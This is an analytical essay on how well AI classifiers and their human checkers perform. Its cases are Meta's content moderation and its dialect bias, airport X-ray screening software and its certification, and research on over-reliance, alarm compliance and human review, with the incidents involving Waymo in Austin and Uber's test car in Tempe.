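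Figures from outside Meta can't settle the dispute. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more wrongful removals, or more people knowing where to report them. Infobae notes that the incidents don't show that each decision was wrong, or that AI made it.

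### Dialects and languages

Moderation errors affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. They estimated from each tweet's wording whether it was in African American English, and trained classifiers on the labels people had given the tweets. On one collection, the classifier wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers.

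Much of the bias was already in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The original labellers had presumably judged the tweets by the norms of their own speech.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck* to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, including reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hateful remarks to condemn them. Three of the four classifiers they tested labelled most of the condemnations as hateful. The fourth made this mistake much less often, but mainly because it flagged very little, and it missed the great majority of the hateful cases.

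Those classifiers are now old, and language models are much better at using context, but they still have related problems. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) asked three language models to rate how toxic texts were in 60 varieties from 10 groups of languages. The models' ratings changed with the dialect, and they matched human ratings even less consistently than they matched each other across dialects. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) ran over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people through seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Different systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. A switch of supplier, like Meta's from Gemini to Muse Spark, could therefore change which groups' posts are removed even if the rules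 stay the same.

Both studies relied partly on text that researchers had generated or altered, which may not resemble what people post. Newer models could also do better. But the systems that Chance and Chang tested on real posts in 2026 also struggled with reclaimed slurs, so the man in Marseille has reason to worry about his joke.

Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If those reviewers misread a dialect in the way Sap's labellers did, the models will probably repeat the mistake, and reviewers who misread the dialect in the same way will mark it as correct when they measure precision. Meta could remedy this fairly cheaply by paying speakers of each dialect to label a sample of removals, then publishing precision separately for each dialect. It already samples posts in multiple languages to calculate the worldwide average.

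### What appeals can and cannot measure

The European Commission reports that users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and that the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Many of those reversals might never have happened without a right to complain. The error rate across all moderation decisions could be different, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

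A short calculation shows how far apart the two rates can be. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong and r the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. Let k be how many times more likely people are to appeal a wrong decision than a right one. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, then

r/(1 − r) = k × e/(1 − e)

With r at 30%, the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on k. If people appeal right and wrong decisions equally often, 30% of all decisions are wrong. If they are four times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, the error rate is about 10%, close to what Meta reports for its removals, and if they are ten times as likely, it is about 4%. But if they are only half as likely to appeal a wrong decision, perhaps because spammers appeal everything while ordinary people give up, 46% of decisions are wrong.

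The value of k probably also differs between groups. People who write confidently in a language the platform supports well will appeal more readily than people who don't. A company that counts reversals to find where its moderation is weak may then focus on the languages whose speakers appeal the most, and conclude that it is doing well in languages where people have stopped appealing.

Independent bodies see an even more selective set of cases. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,000 decisions. It could examine the disputed content in just under 3,000 of them, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. In the other 7,000 or so, the platform never supplied the content and the user won by default. Including these cases would raise the share of decisions won by users to about 88%, but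 most of those wins would be defaults.

Default wins can overstate how often a platform was wrong. Of more than 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100. Where the centre could examine a suspension, it sided with the user only about a third of the time. Meta may well have been right in many of the other cases, but nobody outside the company could check because it withheld the material.

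The reviewed cases show that platforms err in both directions. Among them, the centre thought 52% of the removed items should have stayed up and 63% of the reported items left up should have come down. For reported hate speech, the second figure was 70%, ranging from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. Stricter or looser enforcement across the board would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Judging each post more accurately would reduce both, and Meta says its language models do this.

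### Speed, volume and the people who would otherwise look

The case for automation is strongest where people largely agree on the right answer. According to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026), Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. The 97% is a share of what Meta acted on, so it doesn't show how much Meta missed. The total comes to about 183,000 items a day. Even if each moderator reviewed 1,000 in a shift, more than 180 people would have to do nothing else every day, and each item would stay online until someone reached it.

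Speed also matters for fraud, because an appeal can restore a deleted joke a week later but can't return money a scammer has taken. Meta says one of its new systems stops 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught before.

Reviewing graphic content can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor. That is a large number for one office, but they were all taking part in a lawsuit, so it doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content first among the tasks suited to its new systems. Critics who want a person to judge every post need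 to explain who would review this content, and for how many hours a day.

Automation won't spare everyone from viewing distressing material, because people still have to label examples for the models, check samples of their decisions and judge the cases that the models refer to them. Contractors who are replaced no longer have to see this material, but they lose their wages.

A platform could let software act alone on known abuse videos, spam and scams, and use some of the money it saves to employ reviewers who speak the dialects in which its models misclassify posts. The man in Marseille would then have a good chance of reaching a reviewer who understood the joke when he appealed. Meta says people will keep making its most complex decisions, including those on final appeals against disabled accounts. Its employees say the teams that understand such cases are the ones that have shrunk.

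## Luggage screening: rare threats and secret tests

Airports lack even the lopsided feedback that platforms get from appeals, because passengers don't report the knives that officers failed to find. Real attacks are too rare to show how often screening misses a threat. Testers therefore have to use imitation threats, and governments keep most of the results secret.

False alarms are much easier to count than missed threats. Suppose new software cuts the share of harmless bags it flags from 10% to 5%. On a machine that scans 1,800 bags an hour, staff will have about 90 fewer to check each hour, and they will notice within hours. If the software also detects only 90% of explosives, down from 95%, nobody will notice until someone runs a test. An airport that judges scanners by what it sees from day to day will tend to prefer the one with fewer false alarms, even if it misses more explosives.

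### From the belt to the hand search

Older checkpoint machines X-ray a bag to produce a flat image, in which objects overlap and colours indicate roughly what they are made of. A computed tomography (CT) scanner rotates around the bag and combines hundreds of images into a 3D picture, according to Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection continues its long-standing partnership with Frankfurt Airport*. CT scanners can find some threats that flat images miss, but they are slower. They also cost up to $800,000 each, compared with up to $65,000 for an older machine, according to *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security* (Jacobson, 2026), an opinion piece by a computer scientist who helped design the US scheme for pre-checked passengers.

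Software may mark part of the image. An officer then decides within seconds whether the bag might contain a prohibited item, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. If the officer thinks it might, staff typically test the bag for traces of explosives and search it by hand. In many hold baggage systems, by contrast, software clears most of the bags and officers see only the images it rejects, so no person can catch what the software misses.

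Screening software looks for explosives and weapons in different ways. An explosive can have almost any shape, so the software estimates what each part of the bag is made of from how strongly it absorbs X-rays, then compares the result with known explosives. This method helps little with knives, which may be made of the same steel as spoons. To find knives and guns, engineers train a classifier on many images to recognise their shapes. A scanner can be good at one task and poor at the other, so the claim that it "detects threats" is too vague to test.

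### Frankfurt, Maastricht and a set of artificial images

Frankfurt Airport now uses shape-recognition software on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. Its operator, Fraport, announced this on 22 January 2026, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* calls the rollout a first in Europe and says that security staff make the final decision about each item. Fraport and the German Federal Police had tested the software together for several months. Fraport's *Frankfurt is the World's First Airport to Regularly Use Walk-Through Scanners* explains that the company runs the checks, while the police approve new equipment and certify the officers. That division is sensible, because the body that approves the software isn't responsible for keeping queues short. Fraport's announcement doesn't include a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

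Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands started screening hold baggage with a new system on 1 July 2026. It can scan more than 1,800 bags an hour. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the manufacturer, Smiths Detection, can keep training part of the detection software to find new materials and new ways of packing them, without changing the hardware. The companies involved say that the system's "self-learning algorithms" detect more and raise fewer false alarms.

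"Self-learning" probably means that the manufacturer retrains the software and then installs a fixed new version, which testers can examine beforehand. It could also mean that the software adjusts itself with every bag, which would make it more like Matthias's lift.

Training this software requires images of threats, and few people outside government and the industry have many. The US Department of Homeland Security paid the company Cignal to create artificial ones. The set contains 250 X-ray images that imitate scans from US checkpoint machines, and developers can request it, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. The department wants fewer false alarms and greater accuracy.

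Artificial images can show rare threats as often as a developer needs, and sharing them is less risky than sharing real scans. But 250 images make a small test. Even if every image contained a threat and a detector found them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.2% under the 3/n rule, and that limit would apply only to threats like those in the set. A detector might also learn to recognize traces of how the computer drew the images, which scans of real bags would lack.

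### What a European test result covers

Passenger Terminal Today writes that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, certified the Maastricht hardware and algorithms. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes a more limited role. Laboratories in the participating countries test equipment with shared methods, and ECAC publishes a list of the products that met the standard. Each country's aviation security authority still has to approve the listed products. Since 2020 the European Commission has treated the tests as a precondition for approving equipment in the EU. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined the process in June 2025.

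The 28 July version of the list for shape-recognition software has only two products (ECAC, 2026). One, from the software company SeeTrue, runs on another manufacturer's scanner, and the other, from Smiths Detection, runs on the company's own. The earliest date in the Smiths entry is 10 April 2026, about 11 weeks after Fraport's announcement, so German approval of the Frankfurt software seems to have come first.

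Each entry gives the algorithm's version number and even the trays' part numbers, but no detection or false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell from it whether a product barely met the standard or easily exceeded it.

A test result is valid only for the listed configuration, which includes the algorithm's version, so it doesn't cover a retrained model. Laboratories may not have to repeat every test after a change, because ECAC's managers can endorse the change as "not-affecting detection", as they did for one change to the Smiths entry in May. That seems reasonable for a change such as a new make of tray, but retraining is supposed to affect detection, so it ought to require new tests. ECAC's list of body scanners is consistent with this, since it gives several new versions of one manufacturer's detection software their own dates (ECAC, 2026), although the dates don't show how much testing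 each version received.

There is good reason to insist on retesting, because the luggage detector built by Heidari and colleagues improved on average after it learned from new images but became worse at finding one type of item. If Maastricht's software did the same, the airport might not find out for years. But retesting takes time, and meanwhile the airport would have to use the older version, even if the new one were better at finding a threat that had just appeared. A laboratory could reduce the delay by running each new version on a standard set of images before deciding which physical tests to repeat.

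Changing the scanner is harder to deal with than updating the software. The *CRaFT-XDet* detector scored lower on other X-ray collections. Some detectors need 3D images, so they can't work at the many checkpoints that still have flat-image machines. Jacobson wants the US to keep those older machines in the lanes for pre-checked passengers and use CT for everyone else. This would save money, but airports would need recognition software for both kinds of image, with separate evidence for each.

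### When people search for something rare

The obvious comparison for this software is with people, who are surprisingly bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that an image had no tool in it.

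Rarity might make people worse at seeing the tool, or just less willing to say that they have seen one. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of targets that a person finds and F the share of empty images in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

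sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well the person can tell images with a target from images without one. The criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a target, so it works like a classifier's threshold.

Suppose that people in the tool experiment raised false alarms on 5% of empty images when tools were common. They found 93% of the tools, so their sensitivity was 1.48 + 1.64, or 3.12. When tools became rare, they found only 70%. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their false-alarm rate would have fallen to about 0.47%. In 10,000 images, 100 of which contained a tool, they would then miss 30 tools and raise 47 false alarms. With their old criterion, they would miss seven tools and raise 495 false alarms.

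The stricter criterion produces far fewer mistakes in total, and it is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. People who use it are treating the two mistakes as roughly equal, which is reasonable when the targets are photographs of tools but dangerous when they are bombs.

The evidence mostly supports this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Professionals didn't differ significantly from novices. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) had already found that recently trained US officers miss rare targets too.

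The size of the effect at a real checkpoint is uncertain. The laboratory figures may be too high for two reasons. The smaller studies in Caruso and colleagues' analysis tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. Effects were also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, and officers seldom get such immediate feedback. But the figures may also be too low, because the effect grows as targets become rarer, and real bombs are far rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which appeared in 2–5% of images.

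In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for banned items in cartoon luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Trained officers may do much better, because missing an item in the game has no real consequences.

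Others think the problem is easier to fix than these numbers suggest. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and many of their misses were slips they could correct if given the chance. An officer who can stop the belt and call back a bag has that chance. But haste can't be the whole explanation. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group is described as having tried several ways to reduce misses, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and it also raised the number of false alarms.

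A classifier doesn't have this weakness, because its threshold stays where somebody set it, even after ten million harmless bags. Its owner can choose a low threshold, since a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search. This is probably the best argument for using software at checkpoints, though experiments that pair officers with automation show that the combination has its own problems.

### Fictional threats and undercover testers

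Airports assess their screening officers partly by adding pictures of fictional threats to the X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Officers at one European airport found 88% of these threats, and earlier studies reported rates between about 80% and 90%, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. If the editing leaves visible flaws, officers can spot the threat without recognising the object, and the detection rate will overstate their skill. In the study, 51 professional officers therefore checked 600 of the images for flaws and unrealistic scenes.

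The projected threats also appear more often than real ones, which should make officers more willing to report what they see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested a similar idea with letters. Adding searches with known targets and feedback reduced misses, but it helped most with the kinds of target that appeared most often in the extra searches. So an officer who regularly sees projected knives might not become better at noticing an unfamiliar bomb.

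Another approach is to teach officers what safe items look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item, then searched simulated bags effectively without being trained on the threats. This approach is attractive because an airport can list the ordinary contents of a suitcase much more easily than every future threat. However, the participants were novices in a simulation, and the study can't show how long the benefit would last on the job.

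Covert tests, in which undercover testers carry banned items through checkpoints, give a much worse picture. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says baggage screeners have had miss rates as high as 95%. That number traces back to a 2015 news report about secret US government tests in which testers reportedly got weapons or imitation explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

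An 88% hit rate and a 95% miss rate can both be accurate, because they measure different things. Projected threats come from a library and test how well one officer reads one image. Undercover testers know how checkpoints work and can look for weaknesses, as an attacker would. They also tested the whole checkpoint, including the search of passengers' bodies, so the 95% isn't a miss rate for luggage alone. Seventy attempts by expert testers also can't show how often an ordinary passenger's forgotten penknife gets through.

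Waymo can estimate how often human drivers crash, but luggage screening has no comparable human benchmark. A manufacturer that claims its software is better than people should say whether it is comparing the software with screeners looking at projected threat images or with a whole checkpoint in a covert test.

### What a test with seahorses measured

An advantage of detector studies outside the security agencies is that researchers can publish their results. In June 2026 a team led by Vanessa Pirotta, a marine biologist at Macquarie University in Australia, described software that finds shark fins, dried seahorses and sea cucumbers in 3D luggage scans. Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) reports that the software was 92% accurate, detecting 95% of shark fins, 96% of seahorses and 86% of sea cucumbers.

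The average of those three rates is 92%, so "accuracy" here seems to mean the detection rate, which ignores false alarms. ECO Magazine's *AI Tech Could Spot Smuggled Seahorses in Suitcases* gives a false-positive rate of 13%. If one bag in 10,000 held one of these animals, an airport that scanned a million bags would flag about 92 of the 100 bags with animals and about 130,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,400 would be correct. The airport could raise the threshold and accept more misses, since a missed seahorse doesn't endanger anyone on the plane.

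The size of the study is unclear. Xinhua says the team made nearly 300 scans, while Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026) describes just under 6,000 "bags", about 3,500 of them with animal parts inside. The figures may differ because the team reused its scans. Scientific American shows examples in which researchers had inserted a scan of a specimen into an image of a bag.

All the animal parts came from 68 specimens, so the thousands of images provide much less evidence than they would if they showed thousands of different specimens. If pictures of the same dried seahorse appeared in both training and testing, the software could have scored well partly by recognising that seahorse. The scanner manufacturer Rapiscan also funded the research and sells the kind of 3D scanner the software needs.

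Pirotta told Xinhua that her team can imitate smuggling only "based on what has been detected before". Smugglers who have never been caught may pack differently, and the training images won't include their methods. Explosives detectors have the same problem and far fewer real cases to learn from.

### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

It makes sense to keep some test results secret, because a table of detection rates by threat type would show attackers which type to use. An overall rate is less useful to them because it doesn't reveal specific weaknesses, but a very low one might encourage them to try. Agencies can't solve this by publishing only good results, because people would soon assume that unpublished results were bad.

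But secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge how well screening works. Fraport has spent about €50 million on new security lanes and CT scanners at Frankfurt, and outsiders cannot tell how much safer they have made the airport. Officials can also use secrecy to hide poor work. Americans learned about the 67 successful attempts from journalists, not from the agency that ran the checkpoints. Without independent results, buyers may have to rely on a manufacturer's claims, and the US government brought a case against the scanner maker Evolv over such claims.

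The TSA's planned Gold+ programme would make independent checks more important. According to FedScoop, airports that join could let private companies supply the scanners, maintenance and officers. The union for TSA officers calls this a step backwards, though it has members' jobs to protect. A private company running the screening would have a clear interest in short queues, and its own staff would be most likely to notice a drop in detection.

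ECAC's process is a partial answer, because manufacturers don't evaluate their own equipment and several governments see how the tests work. Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers would do much the same. But laboratory tests of a scanner, unlike covert tests, leave out the officer who uses it at the end of a long shift.

Agencies could also publish more without helping attackers much. Passengers could see from false-alarm rates how often software sends harmless bags for a search, and those rates reveal little about what a scanner misses. ECAC could state how many attempts a product needed to pass, and whether a laboratory tested it again after retraining. National auditors with security clearance could read the detailed results in private.

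Jacobson argues that the TSA shouldn't drop its limit on liquids in hand luggage until it has evaluated the new scanners, including with covert tests. The agency could give the auditors a target for those tests in advance. Afterwards the auditors could announce whether the checkpoints met the target, without saying what the testers carried or where they got through.

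## Does a human check make delegation safe?

Companies often answer worries about a classifier by pointing to the person who checks it. Fraport says its security staff make the final decision about each item, Meta has people review its most complex cases, and a Waymo car can send a request to a remote worker when its software can't confidently interpret a scene. These arrangements all depend on the person catching the machine's mistakes.

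Suppose the software at a checkpoint misses 5% of dangerous bags, and an officer working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can send a bag for a search, together they miss 20% of 5%, or 1%. But if the officer always follows the software, they miss 5%, the same as the software alone. If the officer properly examines half of the bags the software didn't flag and waves the rest through, they miss 3%.

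It matters even more whether the officer can overrule an alarm. Suppose staff search a bag only when the software marks it and the officer agrees. Out of 100 dangerous bags, the software marks 95 and the officer recognises 80% of those, so 76 are searched and 24 go through. Together they catch fewer dangerous bags than either would alone. Airports have a reason to use this rule, since the officer also dismisses false alarms. But the phrase "a person makes the final decision" could describe a checkpoint that misses anywhere from 1% to 24% of dangerous bags.

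The 1% figure also depends on the officers' mistakes being unrelated to the software's. If the bags that the software misses mostly contain thin sheets of explosive, and officers miss 80% of those bags too, together they will miss 4%.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People over-rely on a system when they follow it even though their own judgement would have been better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes this as a trade-off that is often rational, because checking takes effort and the machine is usually right.

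People don't always notice when software influences their decisions. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from pretend software. On ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time when the suggestions were correct, 69% when the software made no suggestion and 42% when the suggestions were wrong. Yet 56% of the people who got wrong suggestions reported that the software hadn't influenced them. A moderator may likewise be sincere but wrong when she says she would have deleted a post even if she hadn't seen the classifier's score.

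Loss of vigilance differs from over-reliance. An over-reliant officer looks at the image but accepts the software's opinion, while an officer who has lost vigilance has stopped looking carefully because real threats are so rare. Showing fictional threats on the screen helps officers stay vigilant by giving them regular feedback, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* links to motivation as well as performance.

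People can also rely on a system too little. After enough false alarms, they start to ignore real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and measure it through compliance, the share of all alarms, true or false, that a person acts on.

### What airport officers do with alarms

Airports use explosives detection software for hand luggage in two main ways. When the software marks a bag, either the bag goes straight to a hand search or an officer looks at the marked area and decides whether the alarm is real. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared both arrangements with having no software, using officers from two international airports. Automatic searches led to the best detection but slightly more false alarms. Experienced officers already found complete bombs well without help, so the software improved only their detection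 of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. Officers with less than a year in the job improved at both.

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a study of officers who judge alarms for themselves. In a simulated screening task, 122 officers each used one of three kinds of software. The figures come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the research centre that ran the study.

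| Software | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms officers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Officers often acted on the wrong alarms, even though the last two columns nearly match, as they would if officers had acted on exactly the correct ones. With the first kind of software, officers dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so together they and the software found far fewer than the software had marked. They did much better with complete bombs, finding 79–88% even when the software marked only 21%. They also dismissed most of the false alarms, so needless searches rose only a little.

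CASRA estimates that 1–2% of images at an airport contain explosives, nearly all of them fictional threats or covert tests. At that prevalence, only about 4–8% of the first software's alarms would be right. If officers kept matching how often they heed alarms to how often the alarms are right, they would dismiss even more real explosives than they did in the experiment.

CASRA therefore recommends that officers send every marked bag for a hand search whenever fewer than half of the alarms are right. Most countries already do this automatically. It isn't practical if the software marks a fifth of all bags, but CASRA thinks airports could search 5% without hiring more staff.

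An alarm can also draw attention away from a threat. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 officers had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images. The software marked 75% of the bombs and made 32 mistaken marks. For one group, all the mistaken marks were on harmless bags. For a second, they were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group saw a mixture. Officers in the second and third groups missed more knives than those in the first, by about eight percentage points. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the mark.

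These officers still used their own judgment. They found 90–93% of the bombs, including most of those the software missed, and rated their trust in it at only about three out of seven. Threats appeared in about a quarter of the images, so the officers had good reason to stay alert. Huegli and colleagues expect mistaken marks to do more damage at real checkpoints, where threats are rarer.

Together, these experiments suggest that officers help most when they look for threats the software missed, and least when they can overrule its alarms. Searching every marked bag by hand stops officers from dismissing alarms, and would probably also turn up a knife they had overlooked because the mark drew their attention elsewhere.

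### Are people and AI better together?

Experiments on other tasks have produced similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. A company can therefore truthfully say that software helps its reviewers, even if the software would make fewer mistakes without them.

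The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified bird pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

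The average human reviewer is most likely to make decisions worse when the software does the job better than staff do, which is also when organisations are keenest to automate it. If Meta's claim about its language models is right, some of its remaining reviewers may be checking software that outperforms them.

The average should be read with caution. An organisation may not know in advance whether its software or its staff will do better, and a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if a person prevents one disastrous mistake. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

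The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its outputs but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else might explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that explanations help people only once they have seen which ones go with wrong answers.

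More recent experiments have measured how often people correct the AI's mistakes, which matters most for a safeguard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of help they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

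Seeing an AI's answers can make a reviewer more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without seeing its answers, the reviewer gets 63 of those 90 right and five of the other ten. When she sees its answers, she gets 81 of the 90 right but only two of the ten. Her overall accuracy rises from 68% to 83%, so an employer who tracks only that figure will see an improvement and won't notice that she catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

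### A wrong answer in Austin

The human check failed differently in Austin on 12 January 2026, because the car had responded correctly. According to the NTSB, the morning was clear and dry, and a school bus was loading passengers with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, but three vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

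While the Waymo waited, another vehicle went past. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. None of these vehicles hit anyone.

The NTSB's preliminary report, published in March, had not determined the cause. The worker might have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. Whatever the reason, the car's designers seem to have chosen to have it treat one person's answer as final.

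Some arithmetic shows why it was a risky one. Suppose the car's software thought there was an 80% chance that the signals were active, and remote workers get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

If driving past children is 99 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that children are there is below 1%. After one "No", the chance is still too high, so the car should keep waiting or ask someone else. A second "No" would lower it to about 0.2% if the two workers' mistakes were unrelated, but they wouldn't be if both workers were looking at the same blurred picture. A "Yes" needs no second opinion, because a mistaken one would only hold up traffic.

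A better classifier might have made the question unnecessary, but the car will always have some questions left to ask.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Uber's safety driver in Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so she had much more control than a remote worker. Uber expected her to watch the road, monitor messages on a dashboard screen, and tag events for engineers to review later. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one some months before the crash.

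She looked up from the show on her phone only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

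In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, even though they had little control over it, and that this protects the system and the company behind it. She named the idea after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public attention settled on the pilots' errors, although automation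 had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The driver could have put her phone away and braked, so she bears some responsibility. But she was the only person who faced criminal charges, even though Uber was also negligent in giving her a job that people are known to do badly, which was to watch for hours for a failure that hardly ever came.

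A careless person could use the phrase "moral crumple zone" as an excuse. One test is whether a conscientious person in the same job, with the same tools, would usually have prevented the harm. If so, blaming the individual may be fair. If even careful people would often fail, most of the blame belongs with whoever designed the job. An officer who dismisses a correct alarm after a shift of false ones has a good claim to be in a moral crumple zone, and the remote worker in Novi might too, depending on what the worker could see.

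### Sending the right cases to a person

Instead of asking a person to watch everything, a system can decide most cases alone and hand over those where a person is likely to help. The cost rule for setting a threshold extends naturally to this. As before, p is the probability that a post is harmful, c_FA is the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss. If the software decides alone, it takes the cheaper option. A review costs r for the reviewer's time, plus e, the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The software should defer to a person when

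min[(1 − p) × c_FA, p × c_M] > r + e

Suppose missing a harmful post counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful deletion as 4 and a review as 0.1. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. If reviewers never made mistakes, the software should send them every post with p between 0.1 and 0.975. If they get 10% of both harmful and harmless posts wrong, the expected loss from their mistakes is 0.4 − 0.3p, and the range shrinks to between about 0.38 and 0.95. If the reviewer just does whatever the software would have done, the expected loss from mistakes is the same as without a review, so a review is never worthwhile.

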